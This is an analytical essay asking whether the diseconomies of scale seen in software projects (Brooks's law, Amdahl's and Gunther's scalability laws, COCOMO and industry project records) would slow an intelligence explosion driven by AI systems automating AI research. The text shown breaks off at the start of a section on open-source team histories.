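# Do the limits on scaling software projects constrain the acceleration of AI research by AI?

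## The question and the classic arguments that size raises cost

Software engineers have held since the 1960s that a program ten times as long takes more than ten times the work, and that a hundred programmers deliver less than ten times as much as ten do. Economists call this a diseconomy of scale, meaning that the cost per unit of output rises as the project or team grows. AI companies have begun to automate AI research by having AI systems design, code, run and judge the experiments that improve AI. Much of that is software work. If software projects become less efficient as they grow, automated research might too, and forecasts of very fast AI progress would need revising.

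Suppose a company replaces its 1,000 researchers with AI systems that can do the work of 1,000,000. Its research might go 1,000 times faster if the work divides cleanly, but only ten times faster if most of the added labour goes into duplicated effort, waiting and combining results. It might hardly speed up at all if something other than a shortage of labour was holding it back.

The numbers in the example are plausible. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many researchers' worth of work one company's computers could supply. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a run of up to eight hours' work in a test of AI research skills. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives 20 million researchers,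 though the true figure could be perhaps ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that are better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Older technologies had similar loops, since better chips run better chip-design tools, but people still did much of the work in between. As AI takes over more of the tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the process that produces the next one. The rapid acceleration that could follow is called an intelligence explosion. The version at issue here involves only software improvements on a fixed stock of chips, because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, while new chips require factories that take years to build.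 The loop speeds up if the workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of new improvements, a condition that growth models write as r above 1, and fades if it doesn't.

Chan and colleagues also list factors that could each hold progress back: shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, training runs that last months, and the difficulty of using many researchers at once. The drawbacks of size fall mainly under the last factor, since researchers may duplicate one another's efforts or fail to find a way to divide the most important research.

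### What a limit could do to acceleration

A limit could stop acceleration, slow it, or cap the speed of progress. An example with invented numbers shows how these outcomes differ. AI software first doubles in efficiency over 12 months. Under full automation and with no limit, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

| Effect of the limit | Successive doublings, in months | Ten doublings take |
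| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 … | 45 months |
| Caps speed: no doubling under 4 months | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 4, 4 … | 57 months |
| Slows acceleration: each doubling takes nine tenths as long as the last | 12, 10.8, 9.7, 8.7, 7.9 … | 78 months |
| Stops acceleration | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 120 months |

Progress continues in every row. Where the limit stops acceleration, progress continues at today's pace. Where the limit caps speed, the explosion happens and then levels off, and how much the limit matters depends almost entirely on how high the cap is. If each doubling takes at least four months, progress can reach three times today's pace. If the minimum is four days, it can reach about ninety times today's pace, which is so fast that few people would call the cap a limit.

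Growth models of this kind, taken literally, yield infinite progress in finite time. Chan and colleagues point out that this cannot happen. Some cap must exist because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

A cost can also be real and have none of these effects. If researchers lose 30% of their time to coordination today, and the AI systems that succeed them also lose 30%, then the 12 months of the first doubling already include the loss, and later doublings shorten exactly as before. A cost constrains acceleration when its share of the effort grows with the workforce or the codebase (all the source code of one system, kept and changed together), or when it sets a minimum time for some step.

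### How to read a scaling exponent

Studies of software cost usually fit the formula cost = a × size^b to their data, where b is called the scaling exponent. If b is 1, cost grows in proportion to size. Cost grows faster than size if b is above 1, which is a diseconomy of scale, and more slowly if b is below 1, which is an economy of scale. The constant a sets the general level of cost and does not affect how small and large projects compare.

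Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gave an early example in *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1974), a *Datamation* magazine extract from his forthcoming book. He cited two studies at the System Development Corporation that both found an exponent near 1.5. The table compares that value with lower ones.

| Exponent b | Cost of a program 10 times as large | Cost per line at 1,000 times the size | Size that 1,000 times the effort buys |
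| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times | 0.5 times | 2,150 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 1 time | 1,000 times |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 2 times | 530 times |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times | 31.6 times | 100 times |

As the last column shows, even at an exponent of 1.5, which is steep, a thousandfold increase in effort produces a program a hundred times as large. A diseconomy of this form reduces the gain from added effort but does not eliminate it, so an exponent above 1 is not by itself a reason to expect that a million researchers would achieve no more than a thousand.

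"Size" can mean the length of a new program, the length of the old codebase that a programmer is changing, or the number of people on the team, and an exponent for one is weak evidence about the others. Cost is also different from calendar time. A diseconomy of scale can arise even without teamwork. Brooks cited measurements of programmers working alone, in which a program of about 3,200 words took about 178 hours to write and debug, and a program half as long took less than a quarter of the time. He admitted that the problems were not strictly comparable.

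### Brooks's law

Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) gives the best-known explanation of why size hurts software projects. It criticizes measuring a job in man-months, which treats twelve people working for one month as equivalent to one person working for twelve. Brooks accepted this for cost, since the total salaries are the same, but not for progress. He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task and don't need to talk to each other, as in picking cotton. This reasoning led to Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

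Adding people to a project increases the effort spent on training and communication. Each newcomer must learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work. This training can't be divided among the newcomers, so the total effort rises in proportion to their number. Communication takes more effort than training. If every part of the task must be separately coordinated with every other part, the effort grows with the number of pairs of workers, which is n(n−1)/2 for n workers. Three workers need three times as much pairwise communication as two, and four need six times as much.

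Brooks gives an example in which three people are to do a 12 man-month job in four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. They reach the first milestone after two months instead of one. Nine man-months of work remain with two months left, which calls for four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so three man-months go to training that the plan didn't include. The other two workers complete two of the nine man-months. That leaves more than seven, because the team also has to divide the job again into five parts, throws away some finished work and needs longer testing. Five trained people cannot do that in the one month left. By Brooks's reckoning, the product is as late as if the manager had added nobody.

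Much of this result depends on how little time was left. New people need training only once, so a project with three years to run would recover the lost month many times over. Brooks himself introduced the law with the words "oversimplifying outrageously". McConnell (1999), a writer on software practice who had long taught the law, went further and said he no longer thought it true. A critic writing for Communications of the ACM accepted the extreme case, that thirty programmers cannot do in a day what one does in a month, but argued that in ordinary cases the law describes only bad project management. Neither objection refutes the two mechanisms, but both suggest that the size of the effect depends on how and when a manager adds people.

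How fast a workforce grows could matter as much as how large it gets. Brooks reported an estimate by V. S. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can grow its staff by about 30% a year before the strain damages its informal structure. At that rate, growing from 1,000 to 1,000,000 people would take about 26 years.

### Counting the pairs

Ten workers form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and a thousand workers form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Making the team 100 times larger multiplies the number of pairs by about 11,000 and raises the number of coworkers each worker could communicate with from nine to 999.

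No organisation of a thousand people works like that. If they are split into 100 teams of ten, with one member of each team acting as its contact with the others, there are 100 × 45 = 4,500 pairs within the teams and 4,950 among the 100 contacts. The total is 9,450, about a fiftieth of the original figure. Grouping the contacts into tens, with one contact for each group, reduces the total to 4,995.

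A million workers with no structure would have about 500 billion pairs. Repeating the step to put them in nested groups of ten reduces this to just under five million, or about five per worker, the same as in the company of a thousand. The number of pairs then grows roughly in proportion to the number of workers, not quadratically. The n(n−1)/2 formula therefore applies to one arrangement, in which everybody must deal with everybody, and organisations exist largely to avoid it. The drawback of nesting is that a question from one worker to another at the far side of the million must pass up through several layers and back down, and each layer can delay or garble it. The contacts who pass messages on also have less time for their own work.

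Brooks wanted to go further than grouping and reduce the number of people who make design decisions. He first considered doing without large teams altogether. OS/360 had more than 1,000 people on it at its peak and took perhaps 5,000 man-years. Ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, would still need ten years for the same work, even if the small team gained another factor of seven by wasting less effort on communication. By then the product might be obsolete.

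Brooks therefore took up Harlan Mills's proposal for "surgical teams" of ten, in which a chief programmer designs and writes the program and the other nine support that work as editor, tester, toolsmith and so on. A project of 200 people then has to coordinate only 20 minds, or 190 pairs instead of 19,900. The evidence was thin, since he could cite only one small trial, though it had gone very well. He added that the system as a whole would still need a single architect.

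### Amdahl's law and the universal scalability law

Besides communication, projects are limited by work that has to wait for other work, and adding people does not shorten the wait. The standard formula for this limit comes from computer hardware. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer then at IBM, argued against building machines from many processors. About 40% of executed instructions went on "housekeeping", the management of data, which seemed to be sequential by nature. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve that share but not cut it to a third of its size, and concluded that housekeeping alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate.

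Amdahl's paper has no equation. In the form that later writers gave it, the law concerns a job of fixed size, of which a share σ is sequential. With N workers it gets done faster by a factor of

N / (1 + σ(N−1)),

and this never exceeds 1/σ. If 5% of a project is sequential, ten workers finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred workers 16.8 times and a thousand 19.6 times. The ceiling is 20.

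The formula can produce any of the three answers for the company that goes from 1,000 researchers to the equivalent of 1,000,000, depending on the sequential share. With a share of 5%, research speeds up by 2%. With a share of about one part in 9,000, it speeds up tenfold. Getting very nearly the full factor of 1,000 requires a share of roughly one part in a billion. At this scale, even a small amount of unavoidable waiting therefore greatly limits the speedup, provided that the job stays the same.

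It may not. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, described three engineering simulations at Sandia National Laboratories with sequential shares between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula would allow them speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, but Gustafson and his colleagues measured 1,016 to 1,021. They had made the problem bigger along with the machine, as users of large computers generally do, by choosing a finer grid or more time steps. Loading the program took about as long as before while the divisible part of the work grew a thousandfold, so the sequential share shrank.

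Research can involve both cases. A million researchers could pursue a much broader programme than a thousand, and Gustafson's arithmetic fits that kind of growth better. A chain of discoveries in which each step needs the previous result is closer to Amdahl's fixed job, and such chains might limit the gains from parallel research.

Amdahl's curve flattens but never turns down. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analysed a formula of his own from 1993, the universal scalability law, in which it can. The output of N workers, as a multiple of one worker's output, is

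N / (1 + σ(N−1) + κN(N−1)).

The parameter σ measures contention, the time lost queuing for shared resources. The new parameter κ measures the time spent keeping everyone's information consistent, and it multiplies the number of pairs. Setting κ to zero gives Amdahl's law. When κ is above zero, output peaks at N = √((1−σ)/κ) and then falls. Gunther himself linked the model to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors.

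If σ = 0.02 and κ = 0.0001, output peaks at √(0.98/0.0001), or about 99 workers. The denominator there is 1 + 1.96 + 0.97 = 3.93, so the 99 workers produce as much as 99/3.93, or about 25, would if they didn't slow each other down.

| Workers | Output with σ = 0.02, κ = 0 (Amdahl) | Output with σ = 0.02, κ = 0.0001 (Gunther) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 25.3 | 22.5 |
| 99 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
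| 200 | 40.2 | 22.3 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 8.3 |

The two columns are almost identical at ten workers, so a study of small teams could hardly distinguish a κ of 0.0001 from a κ of zero. They differ by a factor of nearly six at a thousand workers, so extrapolating from small teams to huge ones is very unsafe, in either direction.

Gunther's classification of computing tasks suggests that κ is likely to be large when many processors write to the same data. Processors updating a shared database do this, so they have to queue and keep the data consistent, whereas searching text in parallel requires neither. A codebase that many programmers edit at once looks more like the database.

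It is uncertain how far the downturn applies to people or to AI systems. The formula has fitted measurements of computer performance well, and *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) discusses it alongside the laws of Amdahl and Gustafson for groups of robots too. But the values of σ and κ in the table are illustrative and were not measured on any programming team. Gunther also proved that the formula describes a worst case, in which all the processors make their requests at the same moment and queue together. Performance is better if they spread the requests out.

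With the same σ and κ, a million workers would produce a hundredth of one worker's output, which is absurd. Real organisations would change their structure long before reaching that size. In the nested groups of ten, each worker has about ten links on average (five pairs per worker, and two workers in each pair), whatever the total size. The average time each worker loses to pairwise coordination therefore stays roughly fixed, and the term that makes total output fall drops out. Without that restructuring, lowering κ raises the peak only slowly, and cutting it to a hundredth of its value moves the peak from 99 workers to 990. For output to still be rising at a million workers, κ would have to be below one part in a trillion.

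### Modularity and Conway's law

A team can split into groups with few links between them only if the program splits in the same way. Whether it can depends on coupling, the degree to which changing one part forces changes in others. Joel Aron of IBM, whose figures Brooks reported, sorted nine large systems by the amount of interaction among their programmers and parts. Programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year on systems with very few interactions, 5,000 on those with some, and 1,500 on those with many. Some of this nearly sevenfold gap may reflect harder problems rather than the interactions themselves.

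In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas proposed a way to keep coupling low. He advised dividing a program by design decisions instead of the more obvious division by steps, such as reading the input, processing it, sorting it and printing it. Each module (a part with a defined boundary) should hide one decision that is likely to change, such as how the program stores its data, and other modules should use that module only through a small fixed interface. His example was a program that builds an index of lines of text. If the programmers changed how the lines were stored, they had to change every module in the version divided by steps, but only one in the version that hid the decision.

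Programmers call this information hiding. Brooks argued in 1975 that every programmer should see all of the work, but twenty years later he conceded that Parnas had been right. IfSQ's *Papers, Presentations and Books*, a catalogue of research on software quality, lists a study in which large programs with information hiding were four times easier to modify than programs without it.

Modularity is the main reason to think that size need not raise cost. If changes stay inside modules, a programmer needs to understand only one module and a few interfaces, however large the rest of the codebase is. This works for changes that the designers foresaw. A change that crosses module boundaries, because the original division was wrong or the program's purpose has shifted, requires as much coordination as ever.

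Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, explained why the boundaries are hard to get right. Two parts of a system can work together only if the groups that design them communicate to agree on an interface. An organisation therefore produces designs that copy its communication structure, which Brooks named Conway's law. Conway described a contract research firm that assigned five people to one compiler (a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions) and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

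Conway's evidence was anecdotal. He later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. In a note in the paper, he acknowledged that the argument might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation between two groups.

Still, counting pairs leaves out a drawback that follows from Conway's law. Cutting half a million channels to five thousand saves a great deal of communication, but it also rules out every design that would have needed the missing channels. Conway thought the first design is almost never the best possible, so an organisation must be able to rearrange itself as its ideas improve. He also thought large organisations are the least able to do so. In research, where the aim is to find out which design is right, this could be a bigger problem than the communication itself.

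### Essential and accidental complexity

The explanations so far concern people and how they communicate. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987) adds a difficulty that lies in the software itself. It distinguishes the essential complexity of the problem from accidental complexity, which comes from the tools of the day, such as awkward machine languages and slow computers. Essential complexity lies in a program's interlocking concepts and in specifying, designing and testing them, and better notation does not remove it.

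Brooks argued that essential complexity grows faster than size. A large building repeats the same elements, but programmers merge similar parts into a single routine, so a larger program has more distinct parts, which interact. He attributed many of the familiar problems of big projects to this complexity, including the difficulty of communication among their members. If he is right, some diseconomy of scale would remain even if a single worker with unlimited patience did the whole project.

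His other argument, about how much any tool can help, has the same form as Amdahl's. Removing all accidental difficulty would make programmers ten times more productive only if that difficulty took up nine tenths of their work, and Brooks doubted that so much was left. Most observers credited high-level programming languages with having already raised productivity at least fivefold. By the same arithmetic, at least four fifths of the earlier work had been accidental.

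Brooks considered artificial intelligence as a possible exception and rejected it. He wrote that the hard thing about building software is "deciding what one wants to say ...". But the AI he considered was speech recognition, image recognition and the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules collected from human specialists. A system that itself specifies, designs and tests software works on the essential part, and the nine-tenths argument does not limit how fast that work can go.

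Current AI may not do the essential part well. Wes McKinney, a software developer, hands nearly all his coding to agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. In a 2026 essay that draws on Brooks's distinction, he reports that agents easily remove accidental complexity but then create more of it by writing needless code. In two of his own projects, agents began to struggle with code that earlier agents had written once the projects reached around 100,000 lines. This is one developer's experience, and McKinney acknowledges that the problem may seem outdated in two years.

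McKinney and Brooks both claimed that complexity grows faster than size, but neither gave an exponent. Brooks's law, Amdahl's law and Gunther's formula don't establish the rate either, because each derives a cost from an assumption about who must talk or what must wait. Only records of what programs and teams of different sizes have actually cost can show how often those assumptions hold and how large the costs are when they do.

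## Industry project records: effort, schedule and project size

Since the 1970s, researchers have collected records of finished software projects and looked for a formula to predict the effort a new project would take. Each record gives at least the program's size and the effort spent on it. *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (Shape of Code, 2016) explains that when effort is plotted against size on logarithmic scales, a straight line fits the points more or less well. The slope of that line is the scaling exponent b.

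Researchers mainly measure project size in lines of code or function points. Lines of code are easy to count, but the total depends on the counting rules and the programmer's style. The US Air Force's cost analysis agency (AFCAA, 2012) distinguishes logical, physical and total lines, and a programmer who copies a routine ten times writes more lines than one who reuses it. Function points count what a program does for its users: the inputs it accepts, the outputs and queries it produces, the files it keeps and its links to other systems, each weighted by complexity. The count is meant to be the same in any programming language. *An Empirical Study on the Factors Affecting Software Development Productivity* (Lavazza, Morasca and Tosi, 2018) gives a figure by the consultant Capers Jones of about 105 COBOL statements per function point, so a program of 1,000 function points would be about 105,000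 lines of COBOL.

### COCOMO II

The best-known formula is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm published in 1981 from the records of 63 projects. Its exponents ran from 1.05 for small teams on familiar work to 1.20 for software embedded in tightly constrained hardware. Boehm's group at the University of Southern California later replaced it with COCOMO II, which it calibrated on 161 projects combined with the judgement of experts. The effort equation is

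effort = A × size^E × (product of the effort multipliers), with E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors).

Effort is measured in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. The constant A is 2.94 in the 2000 version, and the multipliers adjust for things like staff ability and required reliability. The scale factors in the USC manual are precedentedness (how familiar the kind of work is), development flexibility, architecture and risk resolution, team cohesion and process maturity.

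*COCOMO Quick Reference* lists the values of the five scale factors. Nominal ratings on all five add up to 18.97, which makes the exponent 1.10. The worst ratings add up to 31.62, which makes it 1.23. An exponent of 0.91, an economy of scale, requires the best rating on every factor. The diseconomy in COCOMO II therefore depends largely on how people run the project. It also depends on novelty. Going from very familiar to wholly unprecedented work adds 0.05 to the exponent, and much research is unprecedented.

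With the nominal exponent, ten times the code takes about 12.6 times the effort, so output per person falls by about a fifth. With an exponent of 1.23, it falls by about two fifths. The table shows the model's results for a project with nominal ratings throughout. Its schedule column comes from a second equation, explained below.

| Lines of code | Effort, person-months | Schedule, months | Average staff | Lines per person-month |
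| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 37 | 12 | 3 | 270 |
| 100,000 | 465 | 26 | 18 | 215 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,850 | 58 | 101 | 171 |

This is a mild penalty. A program a hundred times as long costs about 1.6 times as much per line.

### Schedule

Acceleration is about time, and a project can be cheap per line and still take years. COCOMO II estimates duration from effort:

duration in months = 3.67 × effort^F, with F = 0.28 + 0.2 × (E − 0.91).

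With nominal ratings, the exponent F is about 0.32, so duration grows roughly as the cube root of effort. A project with ten times the code takes 2.2 times as long and needs 5.6 times the staff.

A manager can finish sooner than this by adding people, but Boehm put the limit at about 75% of the nominal duration, because hardly any project he knew of had finished faster. COCOMO II allows no schedule shorter than 75%, and reaching that limit multiplies effort by 1.43. For the million-line project, this means raising the average staff from 101 to 193 to cut the schedule from 58 months to 43.

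Lawrence Putnam, who studied US Army software projects in the 1970s, proposed a much steeper trade. His equation is

size = C × effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3),

where C stands for the productivity of the organisation. For a program of fixed size, effort is then proportional to 1/time^4, and halving the time takes 2^4 = 16 times the effort. The average team would have to be 32 times as large.

| Time allowed, as a share of nominal | Effort, original COCOMO | Effort, COCOMO II | Effort, Putnam |
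| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 1.08 times | 1.14 times | 1.9 times |
| 75% | 1.23 times | 1.43 times | 3.2 times |
| 50% | ruled out | ruled out | 16 times |

The three models disagree widely even at 75%, where all of them apply. Putnam's fourth power is also sensitive to the slope he fitted when he plotted productivity against difficulty, which he measured as effort divided by the square of time. He fitted a slope of −2/3. With a slope of −1/2, the same algebra would have given a second power, and halving the time would take four times the effort instead of 16. Those two slopes are hard to distinguish with data from only a handful of projects.

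Later tests gave little clear support to the steep trade-off between schedule and effort. Ross Jeffery, in *Time-Sensitive Cost Models in the Commercial MIS Environment* (1987), found that shortening or lengthening the schedule of business projects had no consistent effect on effort. Data on European space and military software look more favourable to Putnam at first. Briand, El Emam and Wieczorek, in *Explaining the Cost of European Space and Military Projects* (1998), fitted effort to program size, peak team size and a factor for reliability, timing and memory constraints. Across 40 projects, effort grew as size^0.44 × team^0.74. Putnam's equation, rewritten with team size in place of time, gives size^0.6 × team^0.8, which is quite close.

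If the fitted relationship were causal, doubling a team would raise effort by 67% and shorten the project by only about a sixth. But managers give bigger teams to harder jobs. If a job needs twice the hours and the manager assigns twice the people, the record shows double the effort even though nobody wasted an hour. There is a hint of this in the same data. Before Briand and his colleagues added the factor for technical constraints, the exponent on team size was 0.99, which would mean that extra people save almost no time. Part of the fall to 0.74 may come from the changed sample, since the earlier fit had 54 projects.

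So the fourth power is poorly supported, though a weaker trade-off between effort and schedule is very plausible, because it follows from the time lost to training and communication that underlies Brooks's law. For AI research, the distinction between size and speed matters more than the exact power. If a company uses a thousand times the labour to build larger programs, or more of them, the effort required grows roughly in proportion to the amount of software (an exponent near 1). If it uses the labour to finish one fixed program sooner, it faces something much closer to a cap on speed.

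However, Boehm's floor on schedule is measured in calendar months and comes from projects whose workers all worked at human speed. An AI system that did each step ten times faster would reduce the time needed for steps that must be done in sequence, which adding people does not do. The COCOMO data contain no evidence of how far the floor would fall in that case.

### The dispute over whether large projects cost more per unit

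Most published regressions find economies of scale in software projects, meaning that effort grows proportionally less than project size. Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, cite a survey of twelve studies in which the exponent on size ranged from 0.66 to 1.49 and was below 1 in eight. COCOMO, by contrast, has a diseconomy of scale at nominal ratings, and most practitioners seem to believe in one.

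Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, tried to reconcile the two views by dropping the single exponent. They argued that small projects have economies of scale, for instance because the cost of tools and management is spread over more output as projects grow, and that diseconomies set in beyond some most productive size. To find that size, they used data envelopment analysis, which draws a frontier through the most efficient projects on record instead of a line through the middle of the data. The most productive size varied widely between settings. Banker, Chang and Kemerer (1994), in *Evidence on economies of scale in software development*, applied the method and standard statistical tests to more data sets and again found both economies and diseconomies.

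In 1992 Barbara Kitchenham, a software engineering researcher, tested the exponents of twelve data sets and found that most did not differ significantly from 1. In *The Question of Scale Economies in Software* (2002) she pointed out that researchers had reached opposite conclusions from broadly similar data, and attributed much of the disagreement to their methods. She thought data envelopment analysis was unsuitable for most software data. A few exceptional projects determine the frontier that this method estimates, so one project with badly recorded hours can move it.

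The largest samples come from the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), which collects project records that companies volunteer. Lavazza and colleagues used its records of 989 new developments and 1,570 enhancements of existing software. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024), a paper mainly about open-source teams, reports that Lavazza and colleagues could not distinguish the exponent from 1 in most groups of projects.

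| Analysis | Sample | Exponent or finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boehm, 1981 | 63 projects | 1.05 to 1.20 |
| Banker and Kemerer | 9 data sets | varies with project size |
| Kitchenham, 1992 | 12 data sets | mostly not distinguishable from 1 |
| Banker and colleagues | 11 data sets | economies and diseconomies |
| Briand and colleagues | 64 projects | 0.73 |
| COCOMO II | 161 projects and expert judgement | 0.91 to 1.23, nominally 1.10 |
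| Lavazza and colleagues | 2,559 projects | mostly not distinguishable from 1; below 1 for Java and Visual Basic, above 1 for PL/I |

### Why one data set can give two answers

Jørgensen and Kitchenham showed that much of this evidence depends on an arbitrary choice between fitting effort as a function of size and fitting size as a function of effort. The two fits would give the same exponent if the points lay exactly on a line, but scatter in real data flattens the slope of each fit. The exponent implied by the second fit equals the exponent from the first divided by r², where r is the correlation between the logarithms of size and effort. If the correlation is 0.8 and the two logarithms have equal spread, the first fit gives an exponent of 0.8, a strong economy of scale, and the second gives 1.25, a strong diseconomy.

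In their own ten data sets, fitting effort to size never produced a significant diseconomy, and fitting size to effort never produced a significant economy. One data set gave a significant result in each direction. Software researchers nearly always fit effort to size, which would explain why they so often report economies.

The same check applies to the space and military projects. Briand and colleagues fitted effort to size and got an exponent of 0.73, with an r² of 0.42. The reverse fit would have given 0.73/0.42, or about 1.7. Ten times the code would take 5.4 times the effort with the first exponent and about 50 times with the second, so we can hardly tell from these records whether there is a diseconomy of scale.

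Jørgensen and Kitchenham discuss three causes of the bias, one of which is error in measuring size. They simulated 3,000 projects whose true exponent was 1, added random errors of about 10% to both size and effort, and estimated an exponent of 0.80. Actual counting errors can be larger. In one set of measurements, different raters' function point counts had a spread of 28%.

But the simulated projects differed in true size by at most a factor of two, which exaggerates the effect of counting errors. Real samples vary much more. The new developments that Lavazza and colleagues analysed ranged from 51 to 7,400 function points, with a median of 322 and a mean of 616. If those sizes roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, counting errors of 28% would cause a true exponent of 1 to be estimated as about 0.95. Miscounting alone therefore does not overturn the ISBSG results, although function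 points may also be a poor measure of how much work a program needs.

Missing variables are harder to deal with. In a Canadian data set, the exponent fell from 0.94 to 0.71 when Jørgensen and Kitchenham added the project's calendar length to the regression. Adding complexity or staff skill might also have raised or lowered it, but few databases record either well.

The last cause is selection. Leaving out the quarter of simulated projects with the least effort lowered the exponent to 0.55, and also leaving out the quarter with the most lowered it to 0.32. Real databases apply such cutoffs. The European Space Agency's database accepted only projects of more than twelve months of effort, and ISBSG analysts routinely discard extreme cases. The wider range of real projects should again weaken the effect, but selection would still bias the estimate towards an apparent economy of scale.

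These biases give some reason to think that the true exponent is higher than regressions typically find, but they don't show how much higher. Values from about 0.9 to 1.2 seem reasonable for projects of ordinary size, and an exponent like the 1.5 in Brooks's early sources seems too high for most of them.

### Larger teams on the same amount of software

In the ISBSG data, hours per function point rise with team size and fall with program size. ISBSG's *The Impact of Team Size and Software Size on Project Delivery Rate* (2010) reports a median of 7.4 hours for teams of up to four people, 10.3 for teams of five to eight, and 16.5 for teams of nine or more. The difference was small on mainframes, where the averages for the same team sizes were 19.2, 19.4 and 20.1 hours.

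ISBSG also adjusted the figures for 508 projects to remove the average effect of programming language and platform, then grouped the projects by both team size and software size. The table gives each group's median difference from the expected hours per function point, so a negative number means the work took fewer hours than expected.

| Peak team | Up to 200 function points | 201–400 | 401–600 | 601–800 | Over 1,000 |
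| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 people | −6.7 | −5.1 | −9.1 | – | – |
| 5 to 8 people | −0.2 | −5.4 | −6.3 | −8.1 | – |
| 9 or more people | +11.0 | +1.9 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −4.8 |

Hours per function point rise with team size down a column and fall with program size along a row, but neither pattern is safe evidence that larger teams are less efficient or that larger programs take less effort per point. Nine people is an oddly large team for a job of under 200 function points, and a likely reason is that the job was harder than its function points suggest. Undercounting the function points would have the same effect, because it would raise the recorded hours per point and move the project into a smaller size class.

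The diagonal is more informative, since real teams grow along with their programs. The figure is −6.7 for small teams on small programs, about −6 for medium-sized teams on medium-sized programs, and −4.8 for large teams on large programs. Effort per function point therefore rises by around two hours as both grow, a small increase compared with the typical effort of about ten hours. This fits an exponent slightly above 1.

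Reviews of the wider literature also find modest losses. Gut and Goldman describe a review of 99 publications, which reported that team size had a moderate negative effect on productivity and project size had a stronger one. Another review reported a slight negative effect of team size.

Work on existing software takes more effort per function point than new development. In the sample that Lavazza and colleagues used, the median new development took about 9 hours per function point and the median enhancement nearly 13. They suspected that maintenance is more challenging, and noted that testers must check the whole application after a change to one part of it. If each change requires that much testing, grouping changes should save effort. Banker, Slaughter and colleagues found this at one organisation, where the most productive size for a maintenance project was larger than 90% of the projects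 in the sample.

That is an economy of scale in the size of the change. The ISBSG records don't show how the size of the existing codebase affects effort, because they give the size of each enhancement but not the size of the application it was made to. This is a serious gap because automated AI research would consist largely of changes to existing code.

### Overruns on large IT projects

A modest average overrun can hide a few very large ones. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%.

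With colleagues, they later analysed 5,392 projects and found that cost overruns follow a power law, so extreme overruns are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. They proposed that failures spread through interdependent components, and showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce the same pattern. An average exponent does not capture this form of the coupling problem. If the explanation is right, a highly coupled system could run near its expected cost for years and then stall badly.

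An overrun, though, compares the final cost with a forecast, not with the size of the program. A project that was always going to cost $30 million overruns by 200% if someone budgeted $10 million. Overruns are good evidence that people underestimate the cost of large IT projects, but weaker evidence that each line of code costs more in a large program than in a small one.

### Limits of the records

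Cancelled projects mostly never enter these databases, because an unfinished program has no final size. If large projects fail more often, as many in the industry believe, the fitted exponents are too low because they leave out the effort spent on those failures. Voluntary reporting probably adds to this bias, since companies have little reason to submit their worst work. Harder projects also tend to get bigger teams, which has the opposite effect and makes the penalty for team size look larger than it is.

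A more basic problem is that these records cover too narrow a range of sizes. ISBSG's 2010 analysis stopped at teams of 52 people. The largest new development in the sample of Lavazza and colleagues took 134,211 hours, or about 75 person-years. OS/360 took around 5,000 person-years, almost 70 times as much, and even the largest software projects have employed only a few thousand people at a time. None of them comes close to covering an increase from 1,000 researchers to the equivalent of 1,000,000. An exponent of 1.1 might still hold at that scale, or coordination might break down in ways that don't appear in teams of 50.

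Each record gives only a project's final size, total hours and perhaps peak headcount. The records don't track a project as its team changes, so every estimate of the effect of adding people relies on comparing different projects.

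## Open-source project histories: team size and output per developer

Open-source software can fill part of that gap, because its version-control records show the same project at many team sizes. Most open-source programmers use Git, a program that stores each batch of changes (a commit) with its author, date and the exact lines changed, and many projects publish their whole history on the website GitHub. A researcher can compare a project's output when it had five developers with its output years later, when it had five hundred.

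The histories don't include hours worked, so studies measure productivity as the output of some period divided by the number of contributors. If volunteers start spending ten hours a week on a project instead of five, this figure can double with no gain in efficiency. A company decides how long its AI systems run, so automated research would gain nothing from the kind of enthusiasm that leads volunteers to work more hours.

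Output is hard to measure too. Counting commits is simplest, but a commit may correct a typo or add a thousand lines. Some studies instead use edit distance, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the old version of a file into the new one.

### Output that grows faster than the team

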